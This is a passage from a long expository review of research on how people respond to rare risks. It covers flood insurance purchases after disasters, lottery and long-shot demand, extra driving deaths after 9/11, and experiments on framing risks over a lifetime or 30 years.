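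The aid rule explains less of Gallagher's results. The increase he found lasted well beyond three years, and people in unflooded counties who had only seen a flood on television had no federal grant to protect. Their response is the best field evidence that attention to a recent event, rather than a change in circumstances, leads people to insure.

### Prices, mortgages, aid and tight budgets

Few people have flood insurance, even in places that flood. According to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), only about 20% of the New York households that Hurricane Sandy flooded had it. People who neglect rare losses would go without insurance, but so would people who find it too expensive or expect someone else to pay for the damage.

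A recent reform provides a test of the effect of price. In October 2021 the program began to base premiums on the risk to each property. New customers paid the full risk-based premium immediately, while most existing customers' premiums could rise by at most 18% a year. In *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025) grouped postal areas by how much the typical premium would eventually rise and compared each group with areas where it would rise by 8% or less.

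| Eventual rise in the typical premium | Fall in new policies by October 2024 | Fall in existing policies by October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% to 34% | 11% | 5% |
| 34% to 94% | 24% | 9% |
| More than 94% | 39% | 13% |

Price matters, and so do tight budgets. Where prices rose most, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of areas and by 32% in the richest. People with little money may drop their insurance without changing their minds about the risk. Some former customers may also have switched to private insurers. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the federal program lost 224,000 residential policies, while private insurers gained 75,000.

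However, price does not explain most of the low coverage. In 2019, before the reform, only 2.2% of households outside the flood zones had flood insurance, although many could have bought it cheaply. Gourevitch and colleagues also think that demand is not very sensitive to price, and that poor information and cognitive biases keep it low. EconoFact's *Fewer US Homes Are Insured Against Floods, Even as Risks Are Rising* (2024) estimates that the program would have lost 81,000 policies in 2023 even without the reform, which added 83,000 to the loss.

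Mortgage rules affect who has insurance, but they did not change when a flood came. Owners with federally backed mortgages must insure homes in a flood zone. Liberty Street Economics' *Flood Risk and Flood Insurance* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that a property outside a zone is 15 percentage points less likely to have flood insurance than one inside, after allowing for differences in local risk. The gap may come partly from the rule and partly from people assuming that homes outside the zone are safe. Enforcement of the rule is weak, and Gallagher calculated from government figures that 97% of buyers had bought insurance by choice.

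Some owners may skip insurance because they expect the government to help them, but the aid they would get is modest. Home and business owners can get cheap loans, and cash for temporary and emergency costs. In Gallagher's data, government aid after the median flood came to $20 per resident of the affected counties, including money for public buildings and roads. Victims would have received more than the average resident, but rarely enough to rebuild a house. Owners could still overestimate this aid, which would be a mistake about the government rather than about the chance of a flood.

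Mortgage lenders also bear part of the risk. An owner who owes nearly as much as the house is worth may be able to default after a flood, leaving the lender with much of the loss. Liao and Mulder (2024), in *What's at Stake?*, show that low home equity distorts borrowers' demand for flood insurance. A borrower with low equity is like a player of gamble L who can avoid part of the loss.

### A hurricane game with fixed prices and odds

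An experiment can rule out most of these alternatives. In a study by Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly, 1,346 people in Florida imagined owning a house worth $100,000. In each of ten periods, a hurricane had a 1 in 25 chance of doing $50,000 of damage. Before each period they could buy insurance that covered the whole loss. They knew the odds, and neither the odds nor the damage changed during the game.

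In *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues report on participants who could buy insurance in each of ten periods. The expected loss was $2,000 per period and the premiums were no higher, so any risk-averse person should have bought insurance every time, whatever had happened before. However, 31% of participants switched between having insurance and not having it at least once, and another 6% never bought it. The remaining 63% must have insured in all ten periods, so most people did not let recent results change their choice.

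After each period, participants rated how they felt about their decision. Most of the uninsured people who were very unhappy after a hurricane bought insurance for the next period. This resembles the rise in insurance purchases after real floods, but learning about the risk can't explain it here, because participants already knew the odds. A few people dropped their insurance after several periods without a hurricane, perhaps because they felt they had wasted the premiums. But insured people were only slightly less happy when no hurricane came, and this did not make them more likely to switch. The game is therefore stronger evidence that regret leads people to buy insurance after a loss than that it leads them to let it lapse.

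Real owners have more reasons than these players did to let a policy lapse, including moving house. Gourevitch and colleagues cite a study of earlier price rises in which about a third of lapsed policies were linked to home sales. Real owners also have much more at stake. But in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, Meyer (2018) found that participants in two experiments learned poorly from experience even though they had a monetary incentive to protect themselves against hurricanes.

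Emotions may have more effect on whether people consider insurance than on how much they will pay for it. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a study in which 1,041 Dutch homeowners said how much they would pay to insure against €60,000 of flood damage at nine different probabilities. People who worried more about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured, were willing to pay something at lower probabilities than others, but were not willing to pay more overall. This fits the idea of a threshold of concern.

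### From planes to cars after 11 September 2001

A single disaster can also lead people to avoid one risk by taking a larger one. After terrorists hijacked and crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, Americans flew less. Airline passengers travelled 20% less distance in October, 17% less in November and 12% less in December than in the same months of 2000. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) investigated whether people drove instead and how many died as a result.

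There are no records of how many travellers drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked at total road traffic. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more than a year earlier. The increase rose to about 3% in the 12 months after them, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, it rose from 1% before the attacks to 5.2% in the last three months of 2001.

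Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996 to 2000, with a small adjustment for the trend in early 2001. The number was above this baseline in all 12 months after the attacks, with 1,505 extra crashes in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this is 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. Science News' *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll* reported an earlier estimate of 353 extra deaths, which covered only the last three months of 2001. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11* summarises a later study by Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, which again put the total for the year at about 1,600.

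Gigerenzer warns that a study without an experiment cannot control for every other explanation, and two patterns in the data suggest that not all these deaths resulted from people avoiding flights. First, the extra crashes were about 4% of a normal year's total, while driving grew only about 2 percentage points faster than before. The extra driving would explain only about half the crashes unless it was roughly twice as dangerous as ordinary driving. Second, the extra crashes peaked in January and March 2002, although rural interstate traffic had increased most in the autumn.

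The later study gives better evidence that increased driving contributed to the rise in road deaths. Deaths rose much more in some regions than in others, and increases in driving best explained these differences. Driving increased more near New York, where stress after the attacks was greatest, but the opportunity to drive mattered more than closeness to the city. This helps to rule out causes unrelated to traffic, but it does not show that fear made people drive more. Cheaper fuel, for example, would also have increased driving most where driving was easy, and longer airport queues would have given even travellers who were not afraid a reason to drive.

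Attacks in Europe had different consequences. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but car traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that people travelled less on the Underground and cycled more after the London bombings of July 2005. Over the next six months there were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected, an increase of 15.4%, and no detectable rise in car accidents. In all three cases, people avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had attacked, but the harm that followed depended on what they used instead.

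Gigerenzer uses the term "dread risk" for an unlikely event that kills many people at once, and discusses three reasons people might avoid such risks. Humans may have evolved to fear losing many members of a small group at once, people may not know how the risks compare, and drivers may feel in control. None seems sufficient to him. Car passengers, for example, have no control but usually feel little fear.

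Some travellers may have had a better reason to drive, since nobody knew in the weeks after the attacks whether more hijackings would follow. It was reasonable to think that flying had become more dangerous. But Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. By that estimate, a 600-mile drive is as dangerous as 50 flights, so it would have been safer than flying only if the risk of flying had risen more than fiftyfold.

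Even so, people who drove may not have believed that the risk had risen that much. How cautiously people act can differ from how likely they think an attack is, as it seemed to among Israeli students after suicide bombings. Traffic counts can't show whether American travellers overestimated the chance of a hijacking or could not stand the thought of one.

### What purchases can show about weighting

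The same problem affects insurance records. Suppose flood insurance costs $1,300 a year and covers damage of $100,000, and the true chance of a flood is 1% a year. An owner who cares only about expected value buys the policy if the decision weight multiplied by the loss they expect to bear is more than $1,300. None of these four owners buys it:

| Judged probability | Decision weight | Loss the owner expects to bear | Value of the policy to the owner |
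| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | $100,000 | $200 |
| 1% | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 2% | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 2% | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |

The owner in the top row underestimates the risk. The second makes no mistake, because the policy costs more than the expected damage. The third overestimates the risk but gives it less weight than that belief warrants, as Barron and Yechiam's students did. The fourth expects the government or a mortgage lender to cover half the loss. A fifth owner might value the policy at $2,000 but be unable to spare $1,300. Researchers who know only who bought insurance cannot tell these five owners apart.

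The true odds are uncertain as well. When the program recalculated the risk to each property, the full price was 63% higher than the old one in the median postal area, partly because the new prices removed discounts. A researcher who judged owners' decisions by the old premiums would have reached different conclusions about who was making a mistake than one who used the new prices.

Changes in coverage over time are more informative than its level, because many of the unknowns stay the same. If the price, the mortgage rules and the physical risk are the same before and after a flood, they cannot explain why people buy more insurance afterwards. That leaves a change in beliefs, in decision weights or in the owners' circumstances. The response in unflooded television markets makes a change in circumstances less likely. To distinguish between beliefs and decision weights, researchers would need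 to ask the same owners before and after a flood how likely they think one is, and match their answers to their insurance records.

A jump in purchases after a flood also doesn't show whether people were wrong before the flood or after it. *Flood Underinsurance* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimates that 70% of uninsured households would benefit from buying flood insurance at current prices. If so, most owners who buy after a flood are correcting an earlier mistake, and letting the policy lapse is the costly error. Travellers who gave up flying for long drives, by contrast, switched from the safer choice to the more dangerous one.

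## Field evidence on rare windfalls: lotteries and long-shot investments

Researchers can tell more easily with lotteries than with risks such as house floods when people act as if an outcome were more likely than it is, because anyone can calculate a lottery's odds from its rules, and even experts can't be sure how likely a given house is to flood. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery?* puts American spending on lottery tickets at more than $100 billion a year. Lotteries return about 60% of their revenue to players as prizes, but the games with the largest jackpots return much less. A $2 ticket for Powerball or Mega Millions, the two games sold in nearly every state, has about a 1 in 300 million chance of winning the jackpot and is worth about 60 cents on average before tax.

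### Jackpots, second prizes and ticket prices

Large jackpots attract buyers, but extra buyers also make jackpots larger, so a simple comparison of jackpots and sales can mislead. *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using chance variation in jackpots across 2,035 draws between 2010 and 2020. The jackpot rolls over to the next draw if nobody wins and returns to its starting value if somebody does. For a given number of tickets sold, chance alone decides which happens.

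They could do the same for the second prize in California, because state law there does not allow fixed prizes and the second prize also rolls over. In 2014, Powerball's second prize there ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million, so its expected value was between about 3 cents and $1 per ticket. To measure the effect of price, they compared sales before and after each game doubled its price from $1 to $2 (Powerball in 2012 and Mega Millions in 2017).

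| Change worth 10 cents per ticket | Estimated effect on sales |
| --- | --- |
| Jackpot's expected value rises by 10 cents | up about 19% |
| Second prize's expected value rises by 10 cents | no detectable change, and probably less than 2% |
| Ticket price falls by 10 cents | up about 5% |

Buyers who cared only about expected value would respond equally to all three changes. Risk-averse buyers would respond least to the jackpot, because an extra dollar means little to someone who has just won $100 million. Real buyers responded to the jackpot more than three times as strongly as to the price. Sales of other lottery games hardly changed when jackpots rose, so people were not just switching from those games.

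Lockwood and colleagues inferred the jackpot's decision weight from these responses. In their model,

response to jackpot / response to price = (decision weight / probability) × value of an extra dollar to a winner

The left side of the equation is about 1.7 / 0.5, or 3.4. The estimated decision weight is 221 times the probability, so buyers choose as if the chance of winning were about 1 in 1.4 million. Together, these figures imply that an extra dollar is worth only about 1.5 cents to a jackpot winner.

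Prospect theory's weighting formula also overweights the jackpot, but it can't explain the lack of response to the second prize. With the 1992 parameters, it weights the jackpot at about 2,000 times its true probability and the second prize, which has a chance of about 1 in 12 million, at about 500 times. But for a buyer with logarithmic utility and lifetime wealth of $1 million, an extra dollar is worth about 50 times as much after winning $1 million as after winning $100 million, which more than offsets the jackpot's fourfold advantage in weighting. Under the formula, this buyer would respond about 13 times as strongly to the second prize as to the jackpot. Lockwood and colleagues got a much better fit from a rule that adds a fixed bonus to the weight of the best outcome, however unlikely, and weights lesser prizes in proportion to their probabilities.

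Perhaps buyers don't know how large the second prize is, since billboards advertise the jackpot. To estimate the second prize in California, a buyer has to look up the last prize pool, check whether anyone won it and guess how much new sales will add. If few people do this, buyers' lack of response to the second prize reflects advertising rather than how they weigh small chances.

### Mistakes, enjoyment and hope

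Overweighting a jackpot is not necessarily a mistake, because the extra weight could partly reflect the pleasure of imagining a win. To estimate how much of lottery spending comes from mistakes, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed 2,879 Americans in 2020 and 2,124 people again a year later. They measured self-control, financial knowledge, statistical reasoning, overconfidence, and beliefs about lottery payouts and how much happier money would make people. They also asked people whether playing seemed fun and whether they enjoyed thinking about winning.

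The top tenth of spenders accounted for 56% of lottery spending, while more than 40% of people reported spending nothing. People with household incomes under $50,000 spent 29% more than those with incomes above $100,000. Among people with similar demographics who enjoyed playing equally, spending was higher for those who reported self-control problems, knew less about finance or made more statistical mistakes. The researchers predicted that Americans would spend 43% less if everyone had perfect self-control, accurate beliefs and the sample's best scores for financial knowledge and statistical reasoning. The predicted reduction was 46% for the lower-income group and 40% for the higher-income group.

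People commonly underestimate the share of revenue that lotteries pay out, which reduces their spending on tickets. The average person thought the share was only 29%, less than half the true figure. People therefore don't need to overestimate the average return to buy a ticket, although they could still overestimate their chance of winning the jackpot.

The 43% comes from comparing different people, so it may not predict what would happen if the same people stopped making mistakes. The self-control measure is especially hard to interpret. People were asked whether they played the lottery too much, and heavy spenders may say yes because they spend heavily.

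If much of the remaining demand is for entertainment, lotteries should compete with other cheap amusements. *Entertainment Poverty and the Demand for State Lotteries* (2014) finds that lottery sales rise with the poverty rate while cinema ticket sales do not, and concludes that people buy lottery tickets out of desperation. But a lottery ticket, unlike a film, offers a poor person a small chance of no longer being poor, and that hope may be worth paying for. Lockwood and colleagues also found that people whose incomes had risen over the previous year tended to report spending slightly more on lotteries, which is hard to explain if desperation is the main motive.

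The researchers estimate that the big jackpot games increase welfare overall, counting both the benefit to players and the revenue for state governments. If bias were twice as large as estimated, the heaviest spenders would be worse off, and if it were more than about 2.2 times as large, the games would do net harm. They suggest that monthly spending limits might help.

This verdict depends on the model attributing about 30% of the overweighting to bias and counting the rest as enjoyment or some other real benefit. Any mistake that the survey missed therefore counts as a benefit. The survey's six measures did not include how likely people thought a jackpot was. Leading economists were divided before the study. In a poll that Lockwood and colleagues cite, 23% thought that state lotteries increased welfare, 28% disagreed and 45% were uncertain or had no opinion.

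### Shops that sold a winning ticket

A single win can also increase a shop's ticket sales without changing anyone's odds. In *Gambling at Lucky Stores*, Guryan and Kearney studied Texas shops that had sold a ticket that won a large prize. In the following week, these shops' ticket sales rose 12% to 38% relative to other shops, and part of the increase lasted up to 40 weeks. The rise was larger for larger jackpots and in areas with more disadvantaged residents.

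Because the draw is random, a past win gives no information about the next ticket from the same shop. But a shop that sells ten times as many tickets as its neighbour will sell about ten times as many winning ones, even though each ticket has the same chance. Customers who notice the winners but not the number of tickets sold could easily decide that the shop is lucky.

Some of the winning shop's extra sales were new spending at first. In *Lucky Stores, Gambling, and Addiction* (2005), an earlier version of the work, Guryan and Kearney found that sales initially rose across the whole postal area. They found no clear evidence that this wider increase lasted, but the winning shop kept some of its extra sales. A nearby win seems to affect where people buy their tickets for much longer than it affects how much they gamble.

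### Long shots and lottery-like stocks

In horse racing, people who bet on outsiders lose a larger share of their stakes on average than people who bet on favourites. They may overweight the chance of a large win, but they may also misjudge each horse's chances, which they have to estimate themselves.

*Skewness Preferences* (2024) analyses about 4.45 million choices in online poker between a safe option and a simple risk with known probabilities. Players strongly preferred positively skewed risks, which offer a small chance of a large gain. The preference was strongest among experienced and unsuccessful players. Long practice evidently doesn't remove the taste for long shots, though people who like them may also play more and lose more.

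Some shares resemble lottery tickets. A newly listed company probably won't become a giant, but it might be "the next Google". In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Nicholas Barberis explains that if investors overweight that chance, they will pay too much for such shares and earn less on average. Several studies have found that shares with more positively skewed returns do earn less afterwards. Overweighting could also explain the poor average returns on newly listed companies, companies close to bankruptcy and highly volatile shares.

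Investors could also overestimate the chance of success. Barberis thinks some indirect evidence favours a taste for skewness instead. Alok Kumar and colleagues found that people in Catholic regions of the United States were more drawn to lottery-like investments than people in Protestant regions. Protestant churches disapprove of gambling more strongly, which could discourage people from acting on such a taste but would not obviously change their estimates of a company's chances. However, the regions may also differ in other ways.

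Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, measured people's taste for long shots directly. In 2017 they gave 2,703 Americans a series of choices with stated odds, some of which counted for real money. One question offered a choice between $8 for certain and a gamble that paid $42 with a 5% chance and $6 otherwise. The sure amount then went up or down depending on the person's answers, until they found the two options about equally good. On average, people valued this gamble at 7% more than its expected value, but they valued gambles at less than their expected value when the larger prize was likely.

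The researchers then looked at the investments of the 741 people who owned shares outside their retirement accounts. Compared with the average person, someone whose overweighting was one standard deviation stronger held 12.7 percentage points more of their share portfolio in individual companies, a large difference given the average of 45%. These people also tended to choose companies with lottery-like returns. By taking risks that a diversified fund would have spread out, they gave up an estimated $2,504 a year in returns for the average shareholder and $351 for the median one.

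The questions gave the odds, so mistaken beliefs about companies could not have affected the answers. Careless answers are a less likely explanation here than in Oprea's experiment with boxes. Each question started near the gamble's expected value, so random answers would tend to stay close to it instead of moving towards the middle of a wide scale. Dimmock and colleagues also controlled for optimism, financial knowledge and skill with numbers. However, the study measured everyone only once, and some other trait could still influence both the answers and the investments.

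Strong overweighting was also associated with owning no shares. The overall market rises fairly steadily and occasionally crashes, so its returns are negatively skewed. An investor who overweights rare outcomes may be too afraid of a crash in a broad fund and too attracted by the chance of a huge gain from a single company.

### Giving up before the payoff

Most long shots have no advertised payoff. A researcher testing new compounds or a company looking for a new kind of customer spends a little on each attempt and may not know whether a large success is possible. They can make the opposite mistake and stop too soon.

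Suppose a company calls a new kind of customer. Each call costs 1. There is a 50% chance that these customers are good prospects, in which case each call has a 5% chance of a sale worth 41. Otherwise no call will succeed. After ten failures, the chance that they are good prospects falls only to 37%. If a first sale would let the company make 100 more calls, another call is worth making as long as this chance is above 14%, so the company should make about 36 calls without a sale before giving up. If the customers are good prospects, a company that gives up after ten failed calls will abandon them 60% of the time.

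This mistake tends to last because a company that gives up learns nothing more, whereas one that is too hopeful keeps calling and collects the evidence that will correct it. Experiments suggest that people stop early. In the 2004 sampling experiment, most students facing a 10% chance of winning 32 stopped looking before they had seen the prize, even though there was no penalty for continuing.

Discovering a rare prize doesn't always lead people to pursue it. Students in experiments by Barron and Yechiam and by Mason and colleagues saw the results of both options throughout, yet still passed up a rare win about three times in four. Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor suggest in *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions* that people who learn from outcomes compare the results and choose whichever option does better most of the time.

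Suppose one option pays 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, while another pays 8 nine times out of ten and otherwise 18. Both average 9, but the first does better in 81% of rounds. People who choose by how often each option does better will pick the first and give up the rare 18. The option with rare bad results usually does better in most rounds, so a preference for winning often can look like a preference for negative skew.

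*The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions in decisions from experience* (Vanunu and Newell, 2025) disputes that the frequency of winning fully explains people's choices. It cites an experiment in which people preferred negatively skewed rewards even when neither option won more often. *Reply to Vanunu and Newell* (Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens, 2025) maintains that the frequency of winning is necessary to explain the choices. Under either explanation, someone who learns from results would tend to undervalue work that usually fails.

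People also seem happier with their results afterwards when good ones were frequent. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* reports two experiments in which people found a series of payments more satisfying when most were fairly high and a few were low. Model estimates suggested that this held for about 90% of participants in one experiment. Someone who finds an activity unrewarding most of the time has a reason to stop even if they have estimated its average payoff correctly.

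### Taleb's case that investors prefer steady gains

Taleb argued in *Bleed or Blowup?* (2004) that investors have the same preference. An investor who "bleeds" usually loses a little but occasionally gains a lot, as in gamble W. One who risks a "blowup" usually gains a little but occasionally loses a lot, as in gamble L. If investors prefer to risk a blowup, they would probably pay too little for investments with rare large gains.

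Options that pay out only after a market crash provide a test of how investors weigh frequent small losses against rare large gains. The buyer usually loses the price, called the premium, and the seller usually keeps it. If investors dislike these repeated losses, the options should be too cheap, and buying them should be profitable in the long run. If investors overweight rare events, the options should be too expensive.

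Most researchers think that investors overpay for long-shot investments. Barberis suggests that giving too much weight to unlikely outcomes could explain why options on extreme price moves appear overpriced. The investment researcher Antti Ilmanen reviewed the evidence in 2012 and concluded that selling insurance against financial catastrophes earns money in the long run but brings sharp losses in bad times. This evidence contradicts Taleb's view that investors pay too little for bets on extreme events.

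In a 2013 comment on Ilmanen's *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, Taleb replied that a few decades without a crash are too short a record to show that selling options on extreme market moves is profitable. According to his figures, an option that pays out only after a move of 12 standard deviations can return 5,000 times what its owner loses on it each day, so one such move in about 20 years of trading would cover the owner's losses. An option at 20 standard deviations can return 230,000 times the daily loss, enough to cover about 900 years of trading. Taleb also objected that Ilmanen had left out the crash of 1987.

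Taleb and Ilmanen disagree less about ordinary options. Taleb accepts that options close to the current market price are too expensive, and he used to sell them himself. Even where sellers profit, buyers may not be overweighting rare outcomes. A crash option pays out when investors are losing money elsewhere, and a risk-averse person may reasonably pay more than its expected value for that protection. For the most remote options, price data don't yet support either view.

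Cheap options would not prove that investors misjudge rare losses, because fund managers may take these risks knowingly. Suppose a fund has a 1% chance each year of a ruinous loss, and its manager gets a bonus for each good year. A manager who stays ten years has a 90% chance of leaving before the loss occurs. Macroresilience (2010), a finance blog, lists this conflict of interest alongside bailouts and investors' irrationality as reasons for taking such risks, and says there is no plausible way to separate their effects in historical market data. Experiments on frequent winning are better evidence for the psychology Taleb describes, because the participants bear their own losses.

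### Advertised prizes and undiscovered ones

Whether people chase a rare payoff or give up on it seems to depend largely on what they know before they start. Lottery buyers see the jackpot advertised before they buy their first ticket, and losing gives them no reason to doubt that the prize exists. Barberis points out that investors can often do without experience too, by reasoning that a struggling company's shares have little further to fall and a lot of room to rise. By contrast, a company calling new customers can judge only from its own results.

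An experiment reported in *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) suggests that people's preference for rare large gains depends on how well they know the full range of outcomes, even when they learn it from experience. People preferred options with rare large gains in a task that let them learn this range well. When they had to learn by choosing, they chose the other options more often, and their predictions of how happy the outcomes would make them showed no preference. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

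Lottery players have access to the stated odds and their own results, and most have seen their tickets lose many times. In laboratory experiments, such feedback makes people less likely to choose long shots, even when the odds are on the screen. Some lottery players may have become discouraged and stopped buying, which would fit the large share of people who spend nothing. Those who still play see a newly advertised jackpot before every draw and hear about other people's wins, while participants in most experiments see only results from the options in front of them. Researchers could test whether seeing the jackpot keeps people playing by changing how often players see it without changing the prize or the odds.

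## Trials of ways to communicate rare risks

Lottery operators advertise the jackpot before every draw, but governments have a harder job persuading people to prepare for floods, because most have never been flooded. Researchers have tried describing rare risks differently and changing what people experience when they take or avoid a risk.

Most trials count a method as a success if more people buy insurance or fasten a seat belt. By that measure, a message that scared everyone into buying flood insurance, including people who live on hills, would be a success. A better test is whether people's choices move closer to what they would choose if they understood the odds and the stakes. People who chose this way would respond more to a large risk than to a small one, would refuse protection that cost much more than it was worth to them, and would change their choices little when the same risk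 was reworded.

### One car trip or a lifetime of trips

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argued in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the risk of any one trip was too small to bother people. They estimated that the chance of dying on a car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years, which raises the probability of death to about 1% and that of at least one disabling injury to about 33%.

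A seat belt study divided 79 people, mostly students, into two groups. The single-trip group read the odds for one trip, with a statement that seat belts were unnecessary because the effort was unlikely to bring a benefit. The lifetime group read the odds for 40,000 trips, with a statement that wearing a belt was important because the effort was likely to bring a benefit. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear a belt more often, while 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. In the lifetime group, 78% supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 54% of the single-trip group.

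The statements told people what to conclude, so the figures alone may not have caused the difference. Participants also predicted only what they would do, and Slovic and his colleagues doubted that the effect would last through many safe trips.

The lifetime figure also leaves out the effort of fastening a belt, which anyone who adds up the risk over 40,000 trips should add up too. If fastening a belt takes three seconds, doing so on every trip takes about 33 hours over a lifetime. If belts halve the chance of death, those hours reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points. On a single trip, three seconds of effort reduces the chance of death by about 1 in 7 million. A person with consistent preferences would give nearly the same answer about whether the effort is worthwhile for one trip as for a lifetime. When the answers differ, the lifetime answer is probably the better guide, because people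 can compare 33 hours with 0.6 percentage points more easily than they can judge 1 in 7 million.

Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, ran a larger trial that also recorded seat belt use, randomly assigning 285 people to eight groups. Four groups received different versions of a radio or television announcement, which said that people make more than 45,000 car trips in a lifetime and that one in three will be seriously injured. A fifth group heard the message 16 more times over the following month. The other three groups saw a film about seat belts without any risk figures, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. Everyone returned after a month. At both visits, a parking attendant noted who was wearing a belt on arrival and departure.

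| Message | Share reporting more frequent belt use, minus share reporting less | Rise in observed belt use, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime risk, at the first visit only | 15% | 1 to 16, depending on the version |
| Lifetime risk, repeated for a month | 28% | 17 |
| Seat belts, without risk figures | 6% | 17 |
| Drunk driving | 14% | 19 |
| No message | −2% | 24 |

The lifetime message looks promising in people's self-reports, but observed use rose most in the group that received no message. Schwalm and Slovic suggest that people may have noticed what the attendant was doing, or that answering questions about accidents made them think about the risk. Each group had only about 35 people, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

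A month later, 87% of those who had received the message only at the first visit correctly remembered the figure of one in three, and 53% said they had previously thought the risk was lower. The message probably exaggerated the danger, because the 1978 estimate counted any injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident, including many that most people wouldn't call serious.

### A yearly flood risk stated over 30 years

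A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage. Giving people the 30-year figure is a simple form of broad bracketing, which means presenting or considering many repetitions of a risk together. In 2020 Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther reported six online experiments, with almost 10,000 people in total, that tested whether broad bracketing leads more people to protect themselves.

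In the first experiment, people started each round with $95. They could either lose $0.45 for certain or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Half of them read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and the other half that it was 26% over 30 rounds. They made this choice 15 times and saw after each round whether the gamble had lost, even if they hadn't taken it. To keep the stakes high, the researchers paid about one participant in 100 according to their choices. The later experiments presented the sure loss as the price of flood insurance.

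| Experiment | People | What was new | Extra share choosing protection in round 1 with the 30-year figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,076 | Abstract gamble | 11.7 points |
| 2 | 2,076 | Flood insurance | 15.2 points |
| 3 | 1,587 | Losses carried over to later rounds | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 1,728 | People living in flood-prone counties | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 1,081 | Horizons of 5, 10, 30 and 200 years | 17.3 points |

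The effect was smallest among people in flood-prone areas, perhaps because 72% of them bought insurance even when they read only the yearly figure. In the earlier flood experiments, about 62% did so.

The difference between the groups mostly lasted for all 15 rounds. In the first experiment, the share choosing protection fell by about one percentage point with each round that passed without a loss, but it fell equally in both groups. The difference usually remained after a loss too, except in the flood-prone areas, where it disappeared in the round after a flood and came back several rounds later. Many insured people there dropped their insurance straight after the flood, and the 30-year group had more insured people to begin with.

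This persistence is surprising, because in other experiments people who see results tend to rely on them and neglect the stated odds. But people can complete 15 rounds in one sitting, whereas a homeowner who reads a leaflet may go 15 years without a flood and has probably forgotten the figure by then.

The length of the horizon made little difference. Stating the risk as 5% over five years raised purchases by 14.1 points compared with the yearly figure, and stating it as 87% over 200 years raised them by 16.8. With short horizons, however, purchases dipped just after round 5 in the five-year group and just after round 10 in the ten-year group, as if people thought the danger had passed, even though the risk was the same every year.

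### Larger numbers and better choices

More people bought insurance when they saw a larger number, but that doesn't mean they understood the risk better. The sixth experiment, with 2,303 people, tested this by showing the same cumulative probabilities over either 10 or 200 years. The yearly risks behind them are very different:

| Stated chance of at least one flood | Yearly chance if the horizon is 10 years | Yearly chance if the horizon is 200 years |
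| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 26% | 3.0% | 0.15% |
| 63% | 9.5% | 0.50% |
| 87% | 18.5% | 1.0% |

In every row, the yearly risk is roughly 20 times as high with the 10-year horizon as with the 200-year horizon. Yet when the stated chance was below 50%, people bought insurance about equally often with either horizon. They took some account of the horizon when the stated chance was higher, but its effect was statistically significant only at 63%. With the 200-year horizon, people who saw 63% were 21 percentage points more likely to buy than those who saw 1%, and with the 10-year horizon the difference was about twice as large.

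Chaudhry and her colleagues think this suggests people understand that the same chance over a longer period means a lower risk. If so, people adjust far too little for the length of the period. Someone with informed preferences would hardly want the same insurance against a 1% yearly risk as against a 0.05% one.

The third experiment raises a similar doubt. Some participants could insure for 350 talers, the game's currency, which was exactly the expected loss. Any risk-averse person should buy at that price, so the 30-year figure moved such people towards the better choice. Others had to pay 1,000 talers. If participants treat the 95,000 talers in the game as all their wealth, someone with logarithmic utility should pay no more than about 436 talers to avoid a 1% chance of losing 35,000, and only someone with a relative risk aversion above about 4.3 should pay 1,000. Some participants may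 be that cautious, but although fewer people bought at 1,000 talers, the 30-year figure raised purchases by about as much as it did at 350.

The fairest version shows people both the yearly and the 30-year figures. In the fourth experiment, people who saw both bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the yearly figure, and 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. Part of the 30-year figure's effect may therefore have come from people overestimating the yearly risk, while the rest remained when they could see that risk. The researchers did not plan this comparison and regard it as tentative.

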